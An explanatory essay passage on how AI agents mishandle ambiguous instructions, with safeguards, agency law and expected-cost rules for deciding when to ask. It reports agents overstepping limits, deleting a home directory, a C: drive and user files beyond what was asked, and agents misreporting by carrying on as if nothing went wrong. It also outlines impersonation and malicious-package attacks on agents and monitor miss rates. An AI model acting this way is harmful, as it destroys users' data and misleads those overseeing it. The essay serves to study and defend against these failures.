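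Acting on everything sounds like a different kind of failure, but it follows from the same logic. Suppose a program selects the items that meet every condition on a list C:

Selected(C) = {x : x meets every condition in C}

If the only condition is "from Sarah" and no message meets it, the program selects nothing. If the list of conditions is empty, the program selects the whole mailbox, because there is no condition for a message to fail. This can happen when a lookup that should supply the condition fails and leaves a blank.

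### Steam for Linux, January 2015

Steam is Valve's program for buying and running computer games. On 14 January 2015, a Linux user called keyvin filed a bug report, which Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces. Keyvin had moved Steam's folder to another drive and put a link in its old place. Steam failed to start, crashed, and reinstalled itself on the next attempt. Keyvin then found that it had apparently deleted every file they owned, including those on a 3-terabyte external backup drive. Most of the important files were also in the cloud.

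Other users traced the deletion to the script that starts Steam. It probably happened like this:

1. The line `STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"` should find the folder that contains the script and store its location under the name `STEAMROOT`. It tries to enter the folder and, if that works, outputs the location.
2. If the script can't enter the folder, it outputs nothing, and `STEAMROOT` is blank. This can happen if someone starts the script by its name alone, because the script then tries to enter a file as if it were a folder.
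3. Later, the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` should delete everything inside Steam's folder. The star stands for every item in the location before it.
4. With a blank in place of the location, the line becomes `rm -rf "/"*`. On Linux, `/` is the top of the whole file system, including any attached drives.

According to GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015), the script did not check the location before deleting, although a programmer had written the comment "Scary!" above the line. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* explains that file permissions protected the operating system, but not the user's own files on any connected drive. TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive* reports that Valve said it could not reproduce the bug, which had affected a "handful of users", but was adding checks.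 The code shows how a blank would cause the deletion, but nobody has established why keyvin's computer produced one.

Writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` instead of `$STEAMROOT` would have prevented the deletion. The script would have stopped with an error because the value was blank; it would also have stopped if the value were missing. A more common precaution, `set -u`, would not have helped, because it stops a script only when it uses an unset variable, and this script had set the variable to a blank value.

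A check for blanks wouldn't catch every error of this sort either. GamingOnLinux quotes a warning that Steam's Windows uninstaller deletes the folder in which the user installed Steam. If the user had installed it directly into `C:\Program Files\`, the uninstaller would delete all the other programs there as well. Nothing is blank in this case, and "the folder Steam was installed to" fits exactly one folder, just as "Sarah's email" fits exactly one message in inbox B.

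AI agents now write such commands themselves, and they have made comparable mistakes. In two reported cases, the agent identified the right target but wrote a command that described a far larger one. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the command line treats an unquoted "~" as short for that directory. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports asking its agent to move a folder to another drive. The agent moved it and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty folder left behind. Because of faulty quotation marks, its command deleted the C: drive instead, and the user lost about 200 gigabytes. A reply in another thread on Cursor's forum, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*,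 calls the problem familiar and warns that this command also bypasses the Recycle Bin.

### Gemini CLI, July 2025

An instruction can also describe a destination that doesn't exist. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and asked it to rename the folder it was in and move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project". According to the AI Incident Database's summary of his report, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the agent tried to create the new folder, failed, and carried on as if it existed. Its attempts to undo the move also failed, and it told Gupta that it had lost his data.

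The Windows command `move` behaves differently when the destination folder is missing. If `plans` is a folder, `move a.txt plans` puts the file inside it. If nothing has that name, the same command renames the file to `plans`. Gupta concluded that the command had renamed each of his files to "anuraag_xyz project" in turn, overwriting the previous one each time, so only the last file remained.

This part of his account is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis. He cited Microsoft's page on `move`, but that page doesn't describe the overwriting, and it says the command prompts for confirmation before replacing a file unless it runs from a batch script. Programmers raised other objections in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage has copied. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file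 name and stops with an error. Another pointed out that the last file should still have been there under the folder's name, but the output Gupta posted showed no such file. A third claimed that Windows would have created the folder. In PowerShell, a different command program for Windows, the `Move-Item` command gives the first file the name of the missing folder and then displays an error, according to Microsoft.

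So the overwriting remains a theory, but Gupta's report shows that the files left the folder and that the agent couldn't find them afterwards. On his account, the agent never checked whether the new folder existed. It might have found out by listing the parent folder, but it told Gupta that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder, which would mean it had tried to move his files to a place it couldn't inspect.

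The agent could also have written a command that works only if the folder exists. One commenter showed that if the destination ends in a backslash, which marks it as a folder, Windows reports that it can't find the path and moves nothing. Another mentioned that the Linux command `mv` has an option, `-t`, that always treats the destination as a folder. With either command, a missing folder causes an error instead of renaming the file.

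Agents often fail to notice such damage. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of reports showing the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The true share may be lower, because people are less likely to post on a public forum about cases in which the agent noticed the problem and quietly repaired it.

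### Checking the command or checking the effect

In July 2026, Anthropic changed the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, so that it asks the user before running `rm -rf` with unresolved variables, according to Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes*. A variable is a name that stands for a value, and it is unresolved if the value isn't known. The change is meant for commands like Steam's, which uses the variable `STEAMROOT`.

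The rule does not cover the other accidents, because the order to delete the C: drive contained no variable and Gupta's agent used a command for moving files. Zhong and colleagues found that such filters are generally unreliable because they check a command's text rather than its effect. An agent can delete a file with `rm`, `find -delete` or a line of Python, and a filter has to recognise every variant.

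YoloFS is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can go back to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, although the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed the user less. YoloFS's designers ran these tests themselves, and 11 tasks is a small sample.

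A list of effects works well against widening, because thousands of deleted files are hard to miss. It would help less in inbox B, where the list would show one reply to one person called Sarah, as the user would expect. To spot the mistake, the user would also need to see the subject of the message or a line of its text. The agent would have to show the list before sending the reply, because a sent email can't be taken back.

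### Matches that somebody else has created

Sarah Lee sent her invoice for ordinary reasons, and it happened to fit the user's words. But people can also create things deliberately to fit an instruction.

An agent that relies only on the words of an instruction lets anyone who can produce a match choose its target. The sender line of an email usually contains an address and a display name, and senders choose their own display names. If a stranger using the name "Sarah" writes to inbox A, "Sarah's email" now matches that message, where before it matched nothing, and a literal agent replies to the stranger. A reply that accepts Thursday may do little harm, but the same agent, told to "Send Sarah the contract", would send it to the stranger too.

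Software developers face this problem with *packages*, bundles of ready-made code that are installed by name from public registries. Anyone can register an unused name. Language models sometimes write code that requires a nonexistent package. Normally the installation fails with an error, but if an attacker has registered the name, it succeeds and puts the attacker's code on the user's computer. Here the model supplied the mistaken description, and the user may never see it.

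In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript and checked the package names against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist, and these included more than 205,000 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. They also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten more times each, and in 43% of cases the same name came back every time. This repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because a name that a model invents only once isn't worth registering.

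Those models are now well out of date, so the percentages don't describe current agents. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate also depends on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request is. Models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard coding test, tended to invent fewer names, which suggests the rate falls as models improve. But a lower rate doesn't make it safer to install a package with an invented name once somebody has registered that name.

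A malicious package can also run without the user noticing. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project containing one. During the build, the package reads the user's private login key and changes the user's settings, but the approval request shows only an ordinary build command. They add that recent attacks have targeted coding agents through compromised packages. These can be real packages that an attacker has taken over, in which case the name is correct and checking that the package exists won't reveal the problem.

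Estimating what the user meant does not remove the risk, because the attacker can supply evidence for that as well. Suppose inbox B also contains a message from a stranger who uses the name "Sarah" and proposes a Thursday. In the earlier calculation, Priya's message had a prior of 0.90 because it was the only one that proposed a Thursday. Now two messages do. If the agent splits the 0.90 equally between them and leaves the other figures alone, the chances become:

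| Message | Prior | Likelihood of "Sarah's email" | Chance given the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's | 0.45 | 0.90 | 78% |
| Priya's | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Sarah Lee's | 0.04 | 0.90 | 7% |
| Not in the inbox | 0.06 | 0.90 | 10% |

The stranger's message fits both the name and the task, so the calculation favours it more strongly than it favoured Priya's on the same evidence. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent has treated the stranger's text as evidence of what the user had in mind.

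Correcting mistakes can even make an agent easier to attack. An agent that follows instructions literally installs an attacker's package only if the package's name exactly matches the one in its instructions. An agent that replaces a missing name with the closest existing one will also install a package whose name is only similar, and attackers register similar names too.

Under either policy, the agent needs evidence from a source that the sender or the package's owner can't control. It can check whether the user has ever replied to the address behind "Sarah", or whether the project's official documentation names the package. If the user has never dealt with that address, the prior for the stranger's message should be far below 0.45, however well its text fits the instruction.

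## Stopping to ask

An attacker can plant an email or register a package name, but the user still knows which email or package they meant. Asking the user gives the agent evidence that the attacker doesn't control. It also takes up the user's time, and a badly worded question does so without clarifying what they meant.

### Looking and drafting first

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent look a fact up when a read-only call can settle it, and ask the user when none can. Their standard also lets an agent ask as soon as a search finds two matches, without opening the second. This keeps the agent from writing to the wrong record, but an agent that hasn't read the records can't describe them, so the user has to open both to answer.

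In inbox B, the agent would first run the lookups that could explain the wrong name or find another Sarah. These take seconds, and one may make the question unnecessary.

The agent can then do whatever part of the task the user can easily undo. For "accept Thursday", it can check that the user is free that day, write the reply, and save it as a draft. The calendar check is still useful if the user meant a different Sarah in a second account.

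The agent has to do the reversible part of a task first. In Liu and colleagues' flight example, the agents started by cancelling the old booking when they should have started by searching for a new seat, which was reversible. An instruction like "Delete Sarah's email" has almost no reversible part, so the agent can do little more than show the user the message it would delete.

A draft can also push the user towards the wrong answer. If a reply to Priya is ready to send with one click, Priya becomes the easiest choice. In the first calculation for inbox B, her message had a 33% chance of being the right one, so a user who sent the draft without checking would be wrong about two times in three. If the agent drafts anything on evidence this weak, it should state its doubt above the draft, so that the user sees it before the send button.

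### Wording the question

Compare two ways of asking in each inbox.

| | Useless question | Useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox A | "I couldn't find Sarah's email. What would you like me to do?" | "I found no email from a Sarah, including in spam and trash. Priya has proposed a meeting on Thursday. Did you mean her message, or one I can't see? I've drafted an acceptance to Priya but haven't sent it." |
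| Inbox B | "Do you want me to reply to Sarah's email and accept Thursday?" | "The only email from a Sarah is a three-week-old invoice from Sarah Lee, and it doesn't mention Thursday. Priya has proposed a meeting on Thursday. Should I accept Priya's proposal, write to Sarah Lee, or neither?" |

The useless question in inbox A is honest, but it leaves the user to do the searching. A user who is sure that Sarah wrote will probably answer "look again". In the useful version, the agent tells the user that no message matched the sender's name, where it looked, and which message they most likely meant.

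The useless question in inbox B only repeats the user's own words, though it seems careful. The user believes that Sarah proposed a Thursday, so they will say yes whichever message they have in mind. Because a yes is equally likely for every message, by Bayes' rule it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the user still most likely means a message that isn't in the inbox. The danger is that the agent now treats that yes as permission. In the retail test, most of the wrong changes that the newest models made after questioning an account followed an answer like this.

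Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, such a "yes" doesn't count. An answer counts only if the agent presented the doubtful claim as unresolved and the user then either resolved it or explicitly authorised the action as it stands. A plain "go ahead" meets this standard if it answers the useful question for inbox B, but not if it answers the useless one, because only the useful question shows the user that the invoice doesn't mention Thursday.

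The question also needs to let the user answer "neither". That is the most likely case in inbox B, and if the agent offered only Priya and Sarah Lee, a user in a hurry might pick whichever seemed closer. The user may also be thinking of a conversation in a corridor, in which case there is no email to answer.

Asking only "Sarah Lee or Priya?" could also lead a user who misremembers the sender to repeat the mistake, since they may well choose Sarah Lee because of her name. The agent should therefore describe each message by details that aren't in dispute, such as its subject and date. A user who reads "invoice" will probably realise at once that the message isn't the invitation.

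If the candidates are two customers rather than two messages in the user's own mailbox, the details that distinguish them may be private. Agents in the retail test revealed a stranger's street by asking customers to choose between addresses. It is safer to ask the customer for a detail and then check it.

### What the law expects of human agents

Agency law covers people who act for someone else, called the *principal*. Courts have often had to decide who bears the loss when an agent follows an unclear order in a way the principal didn't intend.

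*Ireland v Livingston* (1872) was a House of Lords case about an order that a principal had placed with an agent. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent honestly acts on one, the principal can't disown the act by saying he meant the other, because he should have written the order more clearly.

Later judges narrowed this protection. In 1983 Robert Goff said that it applied only in very limited circumstances. He thought that if the ambiguity was obvious from the document itself, the agent might well have to ask the principal before acting, "if time permits", and that modern communications made asking easy. In 2001 Mr Justice Toulson said that an agent who has found a reasonable interpretation must also have behaved reasonably in acting on it.

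The High Court of Justice, in *Cooper v National Westminster Bank Plc* (2009), applied Toulson's test to a bank that should have asked what its customer meant. David Cooper, a tobacco trader, had paid about £135,000 for a banker's draft in euros, a kind of cheque that the bank guarantees. The bank was supposed to post a replacement draft to him in Dublin but kept it at the branch. In July 2003 his solicitors wrote asking the bank to confirm that "the full amount" was in his account, with interest from the previous October. The letter could mean that Cooper wanted either the draft's current value in sterling or his original payment back with interest.

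By then the euro had risen, and the draft was worth £148,992. The bank cancelled it, refunded the original £135,040, and added £2,000 in interest and £500 for goodwill, which left the bank £11,452 better off than if Cooper had collected the draft. Its staff had noticed both the ambiguity and the profit. They referred the matter to two levels of management and then to lawyers, but nobody asked Cooper which of the two he wanted. The judge thought that asking him was obviously the right course.

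American courts reach similar results through the *Restatements*, the American Law Institute's summaries of case law, which courts often follow. Section 44 of the second Restatement of Agency (1958) protects an agent who misreads an order in good faith only if the agent has no notice of the facts that make the order ambiguous. According to comment c, an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act and must ask for clearer instructions.

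The Arizona Court of Appeals relied on this rule in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970). William Gardenhire had sold land in instalments and told the company handling the money to pay his share of each $200 monthly payment to his former wife as child support. The buyers then paid off the balance early, and the company sent the proceeds to her as well. A year later Gardenhire learned that the children were in foster care and tried to cancel his instructions, but the money was gone. The court held that the company should have contacted him when the lump sum arrived.

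Gardenhire's instructions had worked for the monthly payments and became ambiguous only when something happened that they didn't clearly cover. Similarly, "Sarah's email" seems clear until the agent opens the invoice. The agent then has notice of the conflict and should ask. Comment c also covers what an agent *should* realise, so an agent that never opened the message couldn't rely on having had no notice, because one read-only call would have revealed the conflict.

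The third Restatement, from 2006, says more about how an agent should interpret an order. Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*, the agent should first use any meaning it knows the principal has in mind. So an agent that knows this user calls the assistant's messages "Sarah's" may reply to Priya, whatever the words ordinarily mean. If the agent knows of no such meaning, it should interpret the order as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and the facts it has notice of. This second test is close to Smit's public referent, since it relies on the evidence available to that particular agent. Section 2.02 doesn't mention asking, but a reasonable person who opened the invoice would probably ask.

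*Ireland v Livingston* would offer little defence to an agent that replied to Priya without asking. Lord Chelmsford was discussing an order whose words could have either of two meanings, and "Sarah's email" doesn't ordinarily mean an email from Priya. An agent that wrote to Sarah Lee would have a stronger case, but it would struggle to show that it acted reasonably, because Sarah Lee hadn't proposed Thursday.

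The duty to ask also has limits. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered a fraud in which the customer had personally told the bank to pay. The court explained that a bank must make inquiries when someone acting for a customer seems to be defrauding them, because the customer may not have authorised the payment. That reasoning doesn't apply if the customer has unequivocally ordered the payment. By analogy, an AI agent's duty to ask about the target doesn't oblige it to question every clear instruction that seems unwise.

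### How far these rules fit software

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this to apply to AI agents. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly. Incentives and penalties may discipline a human agent, but an AI agent is software, and its designers can build limits into it. They therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to do both. For example, they want agents to explain themselves so that users can see when and how to reverse an action. They also propose that agents give some explanations before acting, so that users can prevent mistakes.

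On this view, section 44 works well as a design requirement because developers can test whether the agent stops when its lookups have revealed two plausible readings. It matters less that nobody can sue the agent. *Ireland v Livingston* is harder to turn into one, because it decides who pays when things go wrong, and a program can't pay. Treating an unclear instruction as the user's own fault doesn't help the user get the right email answered, though an AI company might like the idea.

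*AI Agents and the Law*, an earlier paper by Riedl and Desai (2025), compares an agent's implied authority, its permission to do things the principal never spelled out, with the problem of building AI that acts well on imperfectly specified goals. They think computer science has paid too little attention to disclosure, loyalty, and the third parties an agent deals with. In one of their examples, a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer.

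Loyalty also matters when an instruction is ambiguous. Cooper's bank chose the reading that made it money. An AI company could train its agent to prefer readings that lead to a purchase, or to ask fewer questions because questions make the product look slow. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with the hidden principals an AI agent may serve alongside its user, although she would adapt the law rather than abandon it. *AI Agents are not ready* also finds the analogy with human agents harder to defend than its popularity suggests.

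Noam Kolt, whom Desai and Riedl cite on this point, has raised concerns about the cost of monitoring AI agents and the difficulty users have in overcoming their information disadvantage. A duty to ask eases the second problem, because the agent tells the user what it has found. But every question also adds to the monitoring the user has to do.

### Users who are busy, absent or tired of clicking

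The street check in Zhao and colleagues' retail test showed that an agent can ask a question without completing fewer tasks. But the customer has to be able to answer it, unlike Claude Opus 5.5's requests for an email address the customer didn't have. An agent that gets "I don't know" should ask for a different detail or pass the case to a person.

These results are limited evidence about delay, because another model played the customer and kept the conversation going. A real user may take hours to answer, and by then Priya may have withdrawn Thursday or given it to someone else. Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An AI agent that receives a late "yes" should likewise reread the thread before it sends anything.

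Some agents run overnight or inside other programs, with nobody to answer their questions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent normally tries a safer approach after a second model blocks an action, and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, it ends the run instead, according to Anthropic. Ending the run is a sensible defence against an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous. But if one email in a batch of 50 is doubtful, it would be better for the agent to leave it as a draft with a note and finish the other 49, provided they don't depend on it.

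Users can say in advance what the agent should do, for example "if you can't find it, skip it and leave me a note". The default should be acceptable to the user even if the agent is wrong. "If you can't find it, pick the closest" would have the agent guessing again.

Even a user who is present may not read the question. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, which leads to what it calls *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

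Attentive users would also accept nearly all prompts if nearly all the proposed actions were fine, so the 93% figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would need to know how often users accept an action they would have refused after reading it properly. The figure does show how little protection a prompt gives if users stop paying attention. If a tired user refused 7% of prompts at random, a prompt would stop a reply to the wrong person only about one time in 14.

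It helps to ask less often, but doing so can let more mistakes through. Auto mode first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then has the second model reconsider whatever it flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process missed 17% of the unauthorised actions, and the quick check alone would have missed 6.6%.

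A good clarifying question is harder to answer without reading than an approval prompt. "Allow this action?" has a default answer. "Priya's proposal, Sarah Lee's invoice, or neither?" should require the user to choose, so the interface shouldn't preselect an option. Users will still tire of these questions if the agent asks one for every email.

The agent should not treat one answer as standing permission. Anthropic found that auto mode sometimes let an action through because the user had approved a similar one earlier. If the user once called a message Sarah's and then confirmed that they meant Priya's, the agent can use that next time as evidence of how this user talks, but not as permission to send Priya every reply meant for a Sarah.

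### Acting first and telling the user afterwards

An agent can also act on its best guess and tell the user straight away. Zhao and colleagues' standard allows this instead of checking or asking first, as long as the user hears of it while the action can still be undone. This suits busy users, because they don't have to reply if they agree with the guess.

It works only if there is enough time. Let *T* be the time during which the user can still undo the action. Then disclosure protects the user only if

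time until the agent tells + time until the user reads + time to undo < T

Suppose the agent moves an email to a trash folder that empties after 30 days, and leaves a note that the user reads the next morning. The user still has plenty of time to restore the email. If the agent instead schedules the reply to Priya for ten minutes later while the user is in a two-hour meeting, the reply goes out before the user reads the note, even if the agent wrote the note at once.

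Once the reply is sent, Priya may book a room or turn somebody else down. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on everyone it affects, because a tool that restores the user's records doesn't restore other people's plans. The law on reversing purchases made by agents is unsettled. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether an agent's transaction should count as final before the user has had a chance to check it for errors, and how long a reasonable checking period would be.

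The notice also has to state the doubt. Cooper's bank wrote to him within days of refunding his money, but said his own solicitors had instructed the cancellation. It didn't mention that the instruction could be read another way, or that the draft had been worth more. An agent that reports "Done, I've replied to Sarah's email" makes the same mistake, because it gives the user no reason to check.

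Agents can't count on users to notice the error. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to classify the ways agents depart from what users expect, then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The study collected opinions about described scenarios and did not test what people notice. Still, people who had never experienced a failure thought it harder to notice than those who had, so users may be most likely to miss a reply to the wrong recipient the first time it happens.

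When Zhao and colleagues gave agents a reversible action, the agents seldom disclosed their doubt, so adding an undo tool may not be enough. The software around the agent could require it to leave a note whenever the target differs from the user's description. These notes would need to be rare and prominent, because a user who approves prompts without reading them will probably skim a long activity log too.

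If the user doesn't respond, the agent can't assume that they agree. Cooper's bank argued that he had accepted the refund by staying silent for eight months. The High Court of Justice noted that silence isn't acceptance in ordinary circumstances. The judge found that Cooper hadn't known about the letter or the refund until October, about two months after the bank wrote, and had done nothing afterwards to show acceptance.

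Silence can count as approval if the principal has arranged for it to. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered a document that could reasonably be read as letting agents make provisional contracts, which would bind their principals unless the principals gave notice of refusal. If the other side had relied on that reading and the principals hadn't objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the principals had agreed. A user could make the same arrangement with an agent by saying "send the drafts at five unless I stop you".

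Even prompt and complete disclosure may not satisfy the user. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and others, who found that users often felt regret when an agent did more than they had authorised, even if they rated the result as successful. A user whose agent guessed right about Priya may still have wanted to make that choice themselves, particularly if the reply gave up an afternoon of their time.

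## Choosing between acting, looking and asking

Asking a question takes some of the user's time even if the agent had guessed right. Acting straight away saves that time if the guess is right but may do a lot of harm if it is wrong. An agent can weigh rough estimates of the time and the harm, or follow a fixed rule that ignores how likely the guess is to be right.

### The expected-cost rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

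- *p*, the chance that the agent's best guess is right;
- *L*, the cost of acting on the wrong thing;
- *c*, the cost of asking a question;
- *e*, the chance that the agent still acts on the wrong thing after asking, for example because the user misread the question.

An agent that acts at once is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L. An agent that asks first pays c for the question and still has a chance e of causing the loss, so its expected cost is c + e × L. Asking is cheaper when

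(1 − p) × L > c + e × L,

and dividing both sides by L gives

1 − p > e + c/L.

Put the other way round, the agent should act without asking only if p is at least 1 − e − c/L.

In inbox B, once the agent has learned that Priya is Sarah's assistant, the chance that the user means Priya's message is 80%. Some invented figures, measured in minutes of people's time, show how the rule behaves. A question takes the user one minute, a draft to the wrong person wastes half a minute, and a reply sent to the wrong person takes everyone involved a total of 60 minutes to sort out.

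| Action | L | e | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Lowest p for acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the reply | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | Any | Draft |
| Send the reply | 60 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.983 | Ask |
| Send the reply | 60 | 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 0.883 | Ask |

The agent should draft without asking, because asking is worse than even a wrong draft. Before sending, it should ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure it has the right message. In inbox A, which has no message from Sarah Lee, Priya's message is 87% likely to be the right one on the same evidence, so the agent should ask before sending there too.

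In the last row, where questions work badly, the threshold falls far enough that an agent that is 90% sure should send the reply. The rule favors sending because it loses 6 minutes on average, while asking loses 7, but that doesn't make sending safe. Leaving a draft may be better than either.

The right value of e depends on how the user makes mistakes. A fixed 0.1 suits a user who picks the wrong option one time in ten, whatever the agent proposed. A tired user who tends to approve the agent's suggestion causes an error only when the suggestion is wrong. If that user approves half of the wrong suggestions, then e = 0.5 × (1 − p). This is also 0.1 at p = 0.80, but it falls as p rises, so the threshold for sending is about 0.967 instead of 0.883.

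A wrong draft wastes little time only if the user reads it before sending it. Suppose the user sends some of the wrong drafts without noticing the mistake, and each one wastes an hour. With p = 0.80, asking first takes less time on average once this happens to more than 7.5% of the wrong drafts.

### How much harm a wrong target does

An hour may be too high an estimate for a puzzling reply about Thursday, but it is far too low for some other misdirected emails. In the EU and the UK, an organisation that sends personal data to the wrong person must report it to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists data emailed to the wrong recipient separately in its statistics on reported incidents, where it is regularly one of the largest categories.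 Such statistics show that people often make this mistake, but they don't measure the average harm and they leave out unreported cases.

If "Send Sarah the contract" could cause a hundred hours of trouble, L is 6,000 and the agent needs p above 0.9998 to send without asking. No agent can estimate p that precisely when p depends on guesses such as how often this user mixes up names. In effect, the rule requires the agent to always ask before actions like this, unless asking is burdensome or useless.

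L also depends on whose losses count. Suresh Babu and Indukuri weight the wrong actions in their tests by severity and acknowledge that others might weight them differently. A company that estimates L from its customers' complaints will miss most of the harm to Sarah Lee, who isn't a customer and may never learn that an agent wrote to her.

### When a lookup is worth its cost

Looking something up is a third option. It costs little, but it helps the decision only if some possible result would change what the agent does next. The *value of information* measures this. Write C(a) for the expected cost of option *a* now, and C(a | r) for its expected cost after the lookup returns result *r*. The lookup's value is

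min C(a) − Σ P(r) × min C(a | r),

which is the cost of the best option now minus the average cost of the best option afterwards. The agent should look if this exceeds the cost of the lookup.

In inbox B, the agent estimates an 80% chance that the user means Priya's message, 8% that they mean Sarah Lee's, and 12% that they mean a message somewhere else. Suppose searching the spam folder and the user's second account takes 0.05 minutes of the user's time and always finds the other message if there is one. In 12% of cases, the agent finds the message and can answer it without asking. In the other 88%, the chance that the user means Priya's message rises to 91%, which is still too low to send a reply, so the agent asks. Searching first takes an average of 0.05 + 0.88 × 1 = 0.93 minutes, about four seconds less than the 1 minute it takes to ask immediately.

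The same search is worth far more if the user is asleep and the agent has to send something. Replying to Priya without looking has an expected loss of 12. Searching first reduces this to 0.05 + 0.08 × 60 = 4.85, because the agent then goes wrong only if the user meant Sarah Lee's message. The calculation assumes that a message from a Sarah in the spam folder is genuine, though a message found there could well be from an impostor.

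More lookups may still leave the agent just short of the threshold. If it also finds that Sarah Lee has confirmed payment of her invoice, the chance that Priya's message is the intended one rises to 97.6%. The agent should still ask if L = 60, but should send if L = 30, which lowers the threshold to 96.7%. Nobody can say whether a wrong reply would waste half an hour or an hour, so the rule can't settle cases near the threshold, but in those cases sending and asking lose about the same amount of time on average.

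A lookup can also be worthwhile when the agent will ask anyway, because it lets the agent ask a better question, which lowers both c and e.

### From a scheduling assistant to language models

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out value-of-information theory in a 1961 textbook on statistical decisions, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. Under this theory, a question that always gets the right answer is worth (1 − p) × L to the agent, where p is the probability that the agent's guess is right and L is the loss if it is wrong, because the answer removes the whole expected loss from guessing.

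*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program Horvitz had worked on at Microsoft. LookOut read the user's incoming email, estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. Write G for "the user wants the service" and A for acting. The expected utility of acting is

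p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G).

This is a straight line when plotted against p. Doing nothing gives a second line, and the two cross at the probability above which acting is better. Asking adds a third line, which usually lies between the others at both ends of the graph. The program then has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. If the loss is 0 for acting correctly, L for acting wrongly and c for asking, the upper threshold is 1 − c/L, the same as in the rule above with e = 0.

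The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program can act when it is less sure. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user choose. An email agent that drafts a reply instead of sending it follows the same advice. LookOut could safely do nothing, since nobody had asked it for anything, but an agent that hasn't carried out an instruction at least has to report that.

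Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted the theory for agents built on language models. Their agent works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and predicts how the user might answer each one.
3. For every possible answer, it revises its probabilities and works out how good its best action would then be.
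4. It asks the question with the largest expected gain, if that gain exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping from a vague request. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model reported enough confidence. They report that it matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had the advantage of settings chosen with hindsight.

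One set of results shows how the method performs as the penalty for asking questions rises. Gemini played a mixture of the animal game, with 1 point for a right answer, and the diagnosis task, with 10.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

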